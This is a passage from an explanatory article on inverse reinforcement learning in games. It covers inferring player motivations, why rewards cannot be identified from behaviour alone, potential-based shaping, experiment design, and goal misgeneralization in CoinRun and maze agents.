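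Neither turn alone would have been enough to determine the three weights, because three options give only two independent ratios. Bergerault and colleagues show that even watching an agent play endlessly against one fixed opponent policy may not be enough.

### Motivations in World of Warcraft

Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Beyond Winning and Losing*, applied IRL to World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game in which people control a character, fight monsters, complete quests and join groups called guilds. The researchers used an existing record of over 70,000 players on one server, taken every ten minutes for three years. An action was the player's decision to stay in the current zone of the game world or move to another. Depending on their level, players could choose from between a few and over a hundred zones.

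The motivations came from Nick Yee's survey research on online players, which distinguishes ten. Wang and colleagues took five that they could observe often in the data and gave each a measured quantity:

| Motivation | Measured quantity | Weight for all players |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of gaining levels, relative to the average | 0.40 |
| Relationship | Time spent in the current guild | 0.21 |
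| Teamwork | Number of recent visits to zones with teamwork features | 0.16 |
| Escapism | Length of the recent session and number of days in a row of logging in | 0.12 |
| Competition | Visits to battlegrounds and arenas, where players fight one another | 0.10 |

For each motivation, the researchers first trained a neural network to estimate the action values of a player who cared about nothing else. They trained the networks on the recorded games, so they didn't need a simulator of World of Warcraft or any further information from the players.

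In the second step, they looked for the mixture of the five motivations that came closest to making every recorded choice the best one. For each choice $a$ in state $s$, a slack variable $\xi_{s,a}$ measures how far it falls short of the best alternative $a'$:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \sum_{s,a} \xi_{s,a} \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\big) \ge -\xi_{s,a}$$

Here $Q$ is a list of the five separate action values. The weights and slacks can't be negative, and the weights add up to 1. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many constraints. In the three-turn game, it gives weights of 0.4 for gold, 0.4 for growth and 0.2 for culture. With these weights, the first two choices are as good as any alternative, and the temple on turn 3 falls short by 2.

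The program produced different weights for different groups of players. Players at lower levels had a higher weight for advancement than those at level 50 or above. Warriors had a higher weight for advancement, and priests, whose spells mostly help other players, had a higher one for relationships. Guild members had higher weights for teamwork and relationships, while players without a guild had higher weights for advancement and escapism. The weights for advancement and competition rose sharply around November 2008, when an expansion raised the maximum level from 70 to 80.

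The model predicted the player's next zone correctly 56.5 per cent of the time. A version that gave weight only to advancement was correct 45.9 per cent of the time, and a standard classifier trained to copy the players' moves, 31 per cent.

### What the five weights measure

These results are an advance on comparing totals, because the model has to account for players' choices among all the places they could have gone. But each motivation is still a single indicator that has been given a name. Someone who levels up quickly to catch up with friends will probably get a high weight for advancement, because wanting to play with those particular friends isn't one of the five features. Looking ahead can help IRL identify levelling up as a means to an end, but only if that end is in the model.

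*Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a browser game in which experts touched targets that were all worth one point. If an expert always went for nearby targets first, IRL would assign nearby targets a high reward, even though the expert may just be trying to touch as many targets as possible.

Some of the group differences may also result from how the measures are defined. A player without a guild has spent no time in one, so a measure based on guild membership will fit guild members better. Battlegrounds and arenas count towards both competition and teamwork, which makes those two weights hard to separate. Before the expansion, a player at level 70 couldn't gain levels however much they wanted to, so the jump in the weight for advancement may reflect a new opportunity more than a change in what players cared about.

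Wang and colleagues describe the weights as shares of a player's total motivation, with advancement making up 40 per cent. These shares are hard to justify because one quantity is a ratio, two are counts and two come from lengths of time. Measuring guild membership in weeks instead of days would change all the weights. The linear program also tends to give more weight to motivations that the player's choices barely affect. If players enjoyed the music equally in every zone, a model that put all its weight on music would make every choice optimal and bring every slack to zero. Time in a guild could partly have the same problem, since it grows wherever a member goes.

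There is no record of the players' actual preferences to check the inferred weights against, and predictive accuracy is a weak substitute. When the researchers added random noise to the five weights, accuracy fell only from 56.5 to 52.5 per cent, so noticeably different motivations would predict the players' movements almost as well. They also point out that a player who spends hundreds of hours on solo quests without levelling up may enjoy the quests or may not know a faster way to advance.

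### A test with known strategies

Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, could check their results against known strategies. They simulated 36 battles between two small forces and told one force to assault in 12, flank in 13 and fall back in 11. From the soldiers' positions every three seconds, they learned a reward function for each battle, using distances to friends and enemies and the angles between them as features. For each battle, they then trained a classifier on the other 35 and tested whether it could identify the strategy.

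It was right 72 per cent of the time with the learned rewards and 61 per cent with a summary of the behaviour itself. Always guessing "flank" would have scored 36 per cent. The rewards seem to contain useful information, but with so few battles, their advantage over the behaviour summary is only about four more correct answers. Battles that started at close range were particularly difficult because soldiers died before the force could carry out its strategy.

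The learned rewards describe where a soldier prefers to stand, which is quite different from what a commander wants. To calculate action values, the researchers moved one soldier through a recorded battle while everyone else repeated their original movements, so the enemy never reacted. All three strategies also appeared in the training data, so the test was like testing the Civilization classifiers only on leaders they had been trained on.

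### Recent uses in games

*Scouting By Reward* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "reward" for something much closer to style. It aims to help esports clubs find players who resemble a particular star of Counter-Strike 2, a team shooting game. For each of five professionals, Yan, Yang and colleagues trained one network to imitate the player and another, the discriminator, to tell the imitation from the player's own moves. The reward for a move is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the probability the discriminator gives that the move is the professional's. A move with a $D$ of 0.9 earns 2.3 and one with a $D$ of 0.5 earns 0.7. A high total tells a club that a candidate plays like the star, but two people can play alike for different reasons.

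Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) questioned the assumption that players plan over the entire future. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, they modelled people as looking a limited number of steps ahead, with the number depending on the situation. This raised the accuracy of predicting people's next action from 55 to 65 per cent in a road-crossing task and from 63 to 72 per cent in a driving task. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that IRL also normally assumes a player who already acts almost optimally. This makes it harder to infer the preferences of someone new to a game.

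Preferences may also change during play. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games, where players choose each round how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared pot. Their model allowed people to switch between a cooperative and a selfish reward function. About 21 per cent of participants belonged to a group that switched on nearly half of all rounds. The researchers interpret this as people trying out strategies, and the group did shrink from 41 per cent in seven-round games to none in 30-round games. But someone who contributed at random would also appear to switch about half the time.

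A single set of weights would poorly describe a Civilization player who builds temples for 250 turns and then goes to war. If the actions of den Teuling's human players had been logged, researchers could have tested whether a model that switches between sets of weights finds the turns on which the players reported changing focus.

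## Preferences that behaviour in one game cannot separate

The World of Warcraft model was limited to five motivations, and den Teuling's logs left out the players' actions. Even without these problems, many different reward functions will fit an agent's behaviour. This is true even if the observer knows the rules, has watched the agent long enough to know what it does in every state, and has the right behavioural model, which is the account of how an agent's preferences lead to its choices.

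### Three sources of ambiguity

Amin and Singh list three reasons why behaviour in one environment cannot identify an agent's reward function. A constant reward function, such as zero everywhere, fits whatever the agent does. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the agent's decisions unchanged. Two reward functions that differ by more than such a change may still lead to the same actions in the one environment where the observer watched the agent.

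Constant rewards and rescaling create only minor ambiguities. An agent that wants nothing may behave exactly like one that wants something, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would misjudge some agents with preferences. The observer can instead assume that the agent wants something. Both ambiguities shrink if the agent follows the exponential rule, under which better actions are more likely. A constant reward then fits only an agent that picks its actions at random, and doubling every reward makes the agent's choices more consistent unless its randomness doubles too.

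The remaining ambiguity is more serious. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and pass through y whenever that doesn't make the trip longer. The agent can take exactly the same routes in both cases.

Amin and Singh measured the error in inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour in a single maze. Each maze was a grid of 100 squares, with one square worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried many mazes and several settings of a standard rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour. Even with the best combination of maze and setting, the error on the worst-estimated square averaged more than 5 points. Watching the same agent in other mazes can reduce this error.

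### Gold as a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied when the extra rewards used in reward shaping leave a learning program's best policy unchanged. They found a family of such rewards, each based on a potential, which can be any number that depends only on the state. On every turn, the extra reward is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one.

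Gold can serve as the potential. If $g(s)$ is the gold a player has in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state and $c$ is any constant, the new reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,c\,g(s') - c\,g(s)$$

In an endless game, nearly all of these additions cancel. This turn adds $\gamma c$ times next turn's gold. Next turn subtracts $c$ times the same gold, and discounting reduces that to $\gamma c$ times as well. As long as gold can't grow without limit, all that is left is the term for the gold the player starts with:

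$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,c\,g_{t+1} - c\,g_t\big) = -c\,g_0$$

The player can't change how much gold it already has, so the value of every action in a state shifts by the same amount. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this relation for any bounded potential, and with gold it becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - c\,g(s)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player has 100 gold and no income, and can spend all of it on a temple. The temple brings 1 culture each turn, starting with the turn of purchase. With a discount factor of 0.9, this culture is worth 10 in total. Three players all want culture, but one is indifferent to gold, one is a miser with $c$ = 1, and one is a spender with $c$ = −1. Apart from the culture it brings, buying the temple changes the miser's score by 0.9 × 0 − 100 = −100 points. Keeping the gold for a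 turn changes it by 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10. The spender gains 100 points by buying the temple and 10 by keeping the gold for a turn.

| Plan | Indifferent to gold | Miser | Spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the temple now | 10 | −90 | 110 |
| Wait one turn, then buy | 9 | −91 | 109 |
| Never buy | 0 | −100 | 100 |

The miser's values are all exactly 100 lower than the indifferent player's, and the spender's are all 100 higher, so all three players buy the temple immediately. If they sometimes make mistakes under the exponential rule, they make the same mistakes equally often, because the differences in value between their options are the same. A complete record of their actions would not help an observer tell them apart, although the miser hates parting with gold and the spender enjoys it.

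Actions can still reveal something about a player's preference for gold. A player who gets 1 point per turn for every gold it holds would value keeping the 100 gold at 1,000 points and would never buy the temple, so the purchase rules that preference out. Actions can't reveal preferences in which the pleasure of getting gold and the pain of losing it cancel out over time. There are infinitely many of these, because $c$ can be any number and the potential could also be the number of cities, the size of the army or any mixture of these. Ng and Russell's own 2000 method avoids the problem only by assuming that reward depends on the current state alone, which excludes the miser and the spender.

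Adding an opponent doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes work by two groups who found that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of games with several players. These are the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. One group proved this even when every player has a different potential. A duel between a miser and a spender therefore has the same equilibria as a duel between two players who are indifferent to gold.

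### When the game ends

The cancellation depends on there always being a next turn. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping takes back on each turn what it added on the turn before, so whatever it adds on the last turn stays. Grześ gives the total for a game of $N$ turns, where $U$ is the original discounted reward, $\Phi$ is the potential, and $s_0$ and $s_N$ are the first and last states:

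$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, but the final potential depends on its decisions. In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in a state worth 100 points with a potential of 10, or in one worth nothing with a potential of 1,000. The first is better under the original rewards, but with shaping the agent prefers the second whenever the discount factor is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the game ends fixes this.

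In the temple example, this remedy makes the miser's gold worthless when the game ends, so all three players behave identically until the last turn. If the miser still values the gold it holds at the end, its behaviour changes only late in the game. With $k$ turns left, the temple brings $10(1 - 0.9^k)$ points of culture, and keeping the gold to the end brings $100 \times 0.9^k$. The gold is worth more only when fewer than 23 turns remain, so an observer who stopped watching 23 turns before the end would have no evidence of the miser's preference for gold.

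Adding a constant to every turn's reward can also change a player's behaviour if the players' decisions affect how long the game lasts. An extra point per turn, for example, gives a player a reason to put off winning. Den Teuling's matches varied in length, so a leader's actions in them could in principle show whether it prefers longer games.

### Players who choose partly at random

We might hope to learn more from an agent that makes mistakes, since the frequency of each mistake shows how bad the agent thinks it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much an observer can learn from such an agent in one environment. Their agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is a number λ times the entropy of its choice, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the available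 actions. The best policy for this agent is

$$\pi(a\mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda}$$

Here $Q$ and $V$ include the future randomness bonuses. The larger λ is, the more random the agent's choices are. The observer knows λ, the rules, the discount factor and the probability of every action in every state. Cao and colleagues proved that the observer can pick any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and there will be exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function:

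$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

The formula comes from taking the logarithm of the policy and writing $Q$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. To show that every $v$ works, Cao and colleagues put this reward back into the equation that the agent's true value function $V$ must satisfy:

$$V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_a e^{(r(s,a)+\gamma\mathbb{E}[V(s')])/\lambda}$$

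If $V$ equals $v$, the right-hand side becomes $v(s) + \lambda\log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the logarithm is zero and the equation holds. No other $V$ satisfies the equation. At the state where the gap $V - v$ is smallest, the equation implies that the gap is at least γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the smallest gap can't be negative. The same argument shows that the largest gap can't be positive, so $V$ and $v$ are equal everywhere.

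Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A game with 100 states and three actions in each has 300 unknown rewards. The three action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only 200 independent numbers. The other 100 are the values of $v$, one for each state, which the observer can choose freely.

Suppose that λ is 10 and that a player with 100 gold buys a temple three times out of four and otherwise saves. Let $h$ be the value of still having the gold next turn and $p$ the value of having the temple instead. The difference between the two immediate rewards is

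$$r(\text{temple}) - r(\text{save}) = 10\log 3 + 0.9(h - p) \approx 11 + 0.9(h-p)$$

If the observer assumes that $h$ and $p$ are equal, the player enjoys buying the temple 11 points more than saving. If $p$ is higher by 12.2, the player gets the same immediate reward from both and buys the temple for what comes later. If $p$ is higher by 20, the player finds buying unpleasant, at 7 points less than saving, but does it for what comes later. An unlimited number of observations would determine the three-in-four probability but would not rule out any of the three explanations.

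Any two reward functions that fit the policy differ by potential shaping, once we average over what might happen next. When the reward depends on the state and the action, shaping is therefore the only ambiguity left. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on the same problem in econometrics. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to games of limited length that may have infinitely many states or actions. The potential must be zero after the last turn, as in the temple example, and the observer learns nothing about rewards for situations that never occur.

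### Assumptions that narrow the answer

The observer can choose one reward function from the family by convention. For example, they could assume that saving gives zero reward in every state, which supplies exactly one equation for each unknown value of $v$. The lecture note describes one such convention from econometrics and another from machine learning. But the assumption that saving gives zero reward doesn't come from the player's behaviour. If the player dislikes saving when rich and enjoys it when poor, the observer will still arrive at a single reward function, but it will be incorrect.

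One assumption that is easier to defend is that the player's reward for a given action in a given state stays the same throughout the game. Cao and colleagues show that, in a game with a fixed last turn, this can be enough to find the reward function up to a constant. On the last turn, a choice depends only on its immediate reward and the reward for how the game ends, and the observer must already know the second of these. Ten turns earlier, the same choice has the same immediate reward but more turns follow it, so the change in the player's behaviour helps to separate the immediate reward from the rewards of later turns.

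The method also requires that the player can reach every state by the same turn and that its actions lead to varied enough futures. In one example with three states, A, B and C, the player can go from A to either B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. Seven turns are enough in this case, but the observer needs the probability of each action on each turn, so it must watch the same short game many times. Civilization IV has so many states that a player will hardly ever meet the same one on the same turn in two matches.

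The observer could also assume that reward depends only on the state, as in Amin and Singh's mazes. Cao and colleagues found that, under this assumption, when each action has only one possible result in a given state, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the player can choose between them from some earlier state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

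A game that strictly alternates between a building phase and a war phase fails this condition. With a discount factor of 0.9, we could add 9 points to every building phase and take 10 from every war phase, and the player would make the same decisions. It can't skip either phase, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. In Civilization IV, by contrast, a player can choose between war and peace on most turns, so its choice is some evidence of what it likes.

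### When the ambiguity is harmless

An observer may not need to know which of the remaining reward functions is the true one if they all lead to the same decisions. Skalse and Abate (2024) examine whether they do in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish between having the same best policies and ranking all policies in the same order, and the answer depends on the behavioural model.

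If the agent always takes a best action, the observer learns little about the alternatives. A player who always builds temples may think barracks are slightly worse or a thousand times worse, and may prefer barracks to libraries or the reverse. If the observer sees every action the agent considers best, all the reward functions that fit have the same best policies. But a player who likes two city sites equally and always settles the northern one will look as if it prefers the north. Even when they share the same best policies, the reward functions that fit can rank the other policies differently, except in a game with one state and two actions. This matters to someone choosing between two imperfect computer assistants for the player.

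Mistakes provide the missing information. Skalse and Abate studied the exponential rule used by Ramachandran and Amir, as well as the entropy model used by Cao and colleagues. Under both, every reward function that fits the player's behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, as long as the game and the discount factor stay the same. Someone training a program to play this game for the player can therefore use any of them, since the miser's, the spender's and the indifferent player's rewards would all produce the same program.

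Whether the three players have different preferences depends on what we mean by a preference. If it is a disposition to choose, they have the same preferences within this game. If it is a number in the agent's code, or something a person would report about how it feels to spend money, their preferences differ in a way that their play does not reveal.

### New odds, new opponents

The ambiguity becomes harmful when someone uses the inferred reward in a game with different rules. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the outcome of an action as well as the action itself, which reveals an ambiguity that Cao and colleagues' formula hides by averaging over outcomes. Suppose a player can attack a city with a 50 per cent chance of winning. One player gets 10 points for a win and nothing for a defeat, a second gets 5 points either way because it enjoys fighting, and a third gets nothing for a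 win and 10 points for a defeat. Attacking is worth 5 points on average to all three, so they all prefer peace if keeping it is worth 6.

Better weapons then raise the chance of winning to 80 per cent. Attacking is now worth 8 points to the player who likes winning, 5 to the one who likes fighting and 2 to the one who likes losing, so only the first prefers to attack. The observer could not have predicted from their earlier behaviour which player would do so.

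A much smaller change can be enough if the stakes are higher. A player who gets 1,000 points for winning and loses 1,000 for being defeated is indifferent to attacking at even odds. So is a player with the opposite preferences, who loses 1,000 points for winning and gets 1,000 for being defeated. If the chance of winning rises to 51 per cent, attacking is worth an average of 20 points to the first player and −20 to the second.

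Potential shaping causes less trouble here because, as Ng and colleagues proved, it preserves the best policy whatever the rules are. The miser and the spender would therefore still play alike if temples became cheaper. This holds only if the extra reward is calculated from the gold the player actually has at the new price. An observer who had recorded it as a fixed −100 for buying a temple would still be using the old price in the new game.

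Rewards that differ only by shaping can lead to different behaviour when the discount factor changes. Suppose the temple game now has a 2 per cent chance of stopping after each turn, which has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.882. If the miser's rewards stay the same, buying the temple is worth about −91.5 points and keeping the gold for ever about −84.7. The miser now keeps its gold, while the spender and the indifferent player still buy the temple.

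Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when one ranks them in the reverse order of the other. They prove that, for all three behavioural models and any change in the rules, even in a single state, there are pairs of reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well but have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new game. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless the player's actions make no difference to what happens next.

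These are worst cases, because the proof allows any reward function, including one that gives a player 1,000 points for losing a battle. Most observers would dismiss such a player as implausible. If they are right, the inferred reward may work quite well in a slightly different game. But they would be relying on what they already believe about players, not on the log. Cao and colleagues connect the problem with Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model that only describes their past decisions can't reliably predict the effects of a new policy.

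In a strategy game, changing the opponent can have the same effect as changing the rules, because the opponent's moves help determine what happens after each of the player's actions. Bergerault and colleagues therefore look for a reward function that leads to nearly the same best responses as the true one, which is an easier goal than finding the exact reward. Even this can be impossible if the observer has seen the player against only one fixed opponent policy. For example, a leader that has only faced a peaceful neighbour has not shown how it would respond to an invasion.

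## Changing the game to tell preferences apart

An observer who can change the game can learn things about an agent's preferences that more play of the original game would never show, because rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one setting can lead to different behaviour in another. For example, one match against an invader might show how a leader responds to an invasion, which a hundred more matches against a peaceful neighbour won't show.

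An agent that always takes the shortest path to x in a maze may or may not also like y. To find out, Amin and Singh move the walls and watch the agent again. Its route in a second maze shows that y is rewarding too. In a third, it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If its discount factor is 0.9 and it stays wherever it ends up, the reward at y must be at least $0.9^7$, or about 48 per cent, of the reward at x.

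### An experimenter who can build any game

Amin and Singh also worked out how many environments an experimenter needs if the experimenter can decide where every action leads. They assumed that reward depends only on the state and that the agent always takes an optimal action.

The experimenter first finds the agent's favourite state with a knockout tournament. They pair up the states, and in each state the agent can stay or move to the other state in the pair. If it stays in one and leaves the other, it likes the first at least as much as the second. A single environment can hold all the pairs, so each new environment halves the number of candidates. With 100 states, seven environments are enough to find the favourite, and seven more to find the least favourite.

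The experimenter then offers the agent a gamble in each remaining state. The agent can stay where it is for ever, or accept a chance α of ending up permanently in its least favourite state and a chance 1 − α of ending up permanently in its favourite. If those two states have rewards of 0 and 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α. Suppose the agent refuses the gamble when α is 0.5 but accepts it when α is 0.25. The reward for staying must be between 0.5 and 0.75, so the experimenter next tries an α of 0.375. Each environment halves the range, again for all states at once, so seven environments narrow every reward to a range of less than 0.01. The total for 100 states is 21 environments, and it grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states and an error of ε.

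Experimenters can't redesign Civilization IV that freely. When only a limited set of environments is available, such as mazes where the experimenter can only add or remove walls, Amin and Singh suggest always choosing the environment that will rule out the most reward functions in the worst case. They prove that the number of environments this method needs is within a logarithmic factor of the number needed by the best possible strategy.

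### Adding known rewards

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the experimenter change the rewards as well as the rules. A person has an intrinsic reward function θ, which stays the same from task to task, and each task adds a known reward $R$. The person maximises the sum of the two:

$$Y = \theta + R$$

In one example, the intrinsic reward θ covers the principles of good driving, such as courtesy to pedestrians, and the task reward $R$ might be a reward for parking successfully. Two intrinsic reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task if and only if they differ by the same constant in every state. Doubling θ can therefore change the best behaviour, because $R$ stays the same size and provides a unit for measuring θ. For example, a player who would give up a temple for 4 points but not for 3 values it at between 3 and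 4 points.

The method for finding θ works the same way. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state with a reward of zero, and the experimenter adjusts the bonus or penalty for staying until the person's choice changes. If every reward is between −1 and 1, eight tasks narrow each one to a range less than 0.01 wide, regardless of the number of states.

This guarantee doesn't hold when the experimenter can't choose the tasks. If the same task comes up every day, an observer learns nothing after the first day. An assistant acting for the person can still do well, because it can copy what the person did. Amin and colleagues describe an assistant that tracks the region of possible reward functions and acts on the one at its centre. When the assistant makes a serious mistake, the person demonstrates the best behaviour, which rules out the half of the region where the assistant's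 plan would have been better. The assistant makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ such mistakes. So it may serve someone for years without a mistake and still not have identified their preferences, because the tasks that would have revealed the gaps never came up.

### When two environments are enough

Each new environment reveals more about the preferences of an agent that chooses partly at random. With λ at 10, three explanations fitted the player who buys a temple three times out of four: the immediate reward for buying is 11 points higher than for saving, the same, or 7 points lower. If the game ended straight after this choice, and gold and temples were worth nothing afterwards, only the immediate reward would matter. The player would then buy the temple three times out of four under the first explanation, half the time under the second and one time in three under the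 third.

Ending the game amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. Cao and colleagues give a general condition for when two discount factors, or two sets of rules, are enough. In one environment, an observer can alter the reward function by $w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')]$, for any function $w$ of the state, without changing the agent's behaviour. An alteration that makes no difference in either environment must therefore satisfy

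$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')\mid s,a] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')\mid s,a]$$

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if this is possible only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. In that case, the reward function is known up to a constant. With 100 states and three actions, there are 300 equations and only 200 unknowns, so the condition will usually hold if the actions have varied enough effects.

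In a game that strictly alternates between building and war, even changing the discount factor reveals nothing about which phase the player prefers. Modifying the game to let the player stay in either phase would solve this problem.

In practice, the two environments also need to be quite different. In the temple example, the observer works out how much of the temple's appeal lies in the future by dividing the change in behaviour by the change in the discount factor. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to zero, the observer divides by 0.9. If it falls only to 0.89, the observer divides by 0.01, which multiplies any error in measuring the player's choices by 100.

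Changing the rules doesn't distinguish the miser from a player indifferent to gold, because the two still act alike, but changing the discount factor does. Cao and colleagues' result doesn't cover the rule change, because it assumes that an action in a given state brings the same reward in both environments, and the miser's displeasure at buying a temple depends on the price. An observer who applied the result anyway would conclude that the miser was indifferent to gold.

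### Moving the coin

In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going right required the same moves. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

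The share of coins collected is a poor indicator here, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from an interest in coins. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, using an invisible coin to measure how often an agent would hit one by accident. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so it may have attracted them slightly.

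"Go to the wall" also fitted the agent's behaviour in the training levels. To test it, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so its moves fit "go right" better. But the agent also has a critic, a component that estimates how many points to expect from each position. These estimates were highest next to the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent therefore prefers going right if a preference is a disposition to choose, but if a preference is a number inside the agent, the best candidate is the critic's estimate, which favours the wall. Neither definition gives a preference for the coin, although only the coin ever earned the agent points.

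A little variety in training was enough to change this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they appeared.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one, and they explain why the share of such levels matters. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of levels are distinguishing, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average score by at most α. Training that gets within ε of the best possible score can therefore leave the wrong goal in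 place whenever α is no larger than ε. In their experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese. When the cheese was usually in one corner, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the training levels. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating cheese and dish in 1 per cent of levels was enough.

The same arithmetic applies to reading game logs. If two preferences lead to different moves in only one match in a thousand, a log of a thousand matches contains about one match that helps tell them apart.

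Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by training on the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, because these tend to be the distinguishing levels. When 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, every version of this method taught the mouse to look for the cheese in the corner mazes. But the method needs a good estimate of the best possible score. In a more complicated game with keys and chests, one version had to estimate that score from the agent's own results and did worse than ordinary training.

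### A taste for gold or a use for it

The keys-and-chests game closely parallels the problem of gold. Agents get points only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where picking up every key is sensible, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

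A researcher could test a strategy-game player in the same way by giving it more gold than it can spend, then offering it a choice between more gold and something else. A player that wants gold only to buy things should take the other option. But this test can mislead, as the keys experiment shows. The agent had never had a surplus of keys in training, so it may have been following a habit that had always worked.

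Another test is to make gold worthless near the end of the game. Gold doesn't count towards the score in Civilization IV, so if players can't buy anything in the last 20 turns, those who want gold only to buy things should spend it beforehand and then stop collecting it. In the invented game with one temple, barracks or library, seeing a player collect gold raised the probability that it loves gold from 50 to only 60 per cent. If gold can't buy anything there, only a player who loves it has a reason to collect it. Even if every player makes the wrong choice one time in ten, seeing a player collect gold then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability to 90 per cent.

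The researcher could stop culture from expanding borders and turn off the cultural victory. A player who wanted territory should then build fewer temples.

| Change to the game | A player who only uses it | A player who likes it | Another reason for the second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus of gold | Stops giving up other things for gold | Keeps collecting gold | Habit from games where gold was scarce |
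| Gold worthless near the end | Spends it beforehand | Holds on to it | Not planning for the end |
| Culture has no effect on borders or victory | Builds fewer temples | Keeps building temples | Interest in religion |

These tests only work on an agent that takes the new rules into account. A person can do this if someone explains the rules. A scripted leader may keep building temples only because nobody has updated the value its code assigns to them.

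A better test for scripted leaders would be to change one preference weight and leave everything else alone. Hatshepsut could play one set of matches with her usual culture weight of 5 and another with a weight of 0, on the same maps and against the same opponents. She would be Creative and Spiritual in both, so neither trait could explain a difference in culture between the two sets.

### One weight at a time in Counter-Strike

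In 2012, Machado, Pappa and Chaimowicz ran an experiment of this kind in a different game, described in *Characterizing and Modeling Agents in Digital Games*. They said that Civilization IV's artificial intelligence isn't easy to change. That is true of the code, but they also describe the game's files, which include the leaders' preferences, as open to modification, so editing a single weight seems feasible.

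Machado and colleagues chose Counter-Strike, a shooting game in which terrorists try to plant a bomb and counter-terrorists try to stop them or defuse it. They could edit the program that controls the computer players, which gives each player a priority for several tasks, including 0.88 for defusing bombs, 0.90 for attacking, 0.91 for seeking cover and 0.92 for hiding. They varied only the priority for defusing bombs, and only for the counter-terrorists. For each of five values, two teams of four played ten 30-minute games on the same map. The score is the terrorists' wins minus the counter-terrorists' wins, divided by the number of rounds.

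| Weight for defusing bombs | Average score | 95% margin | Rounds won by counter-terrorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 14% |
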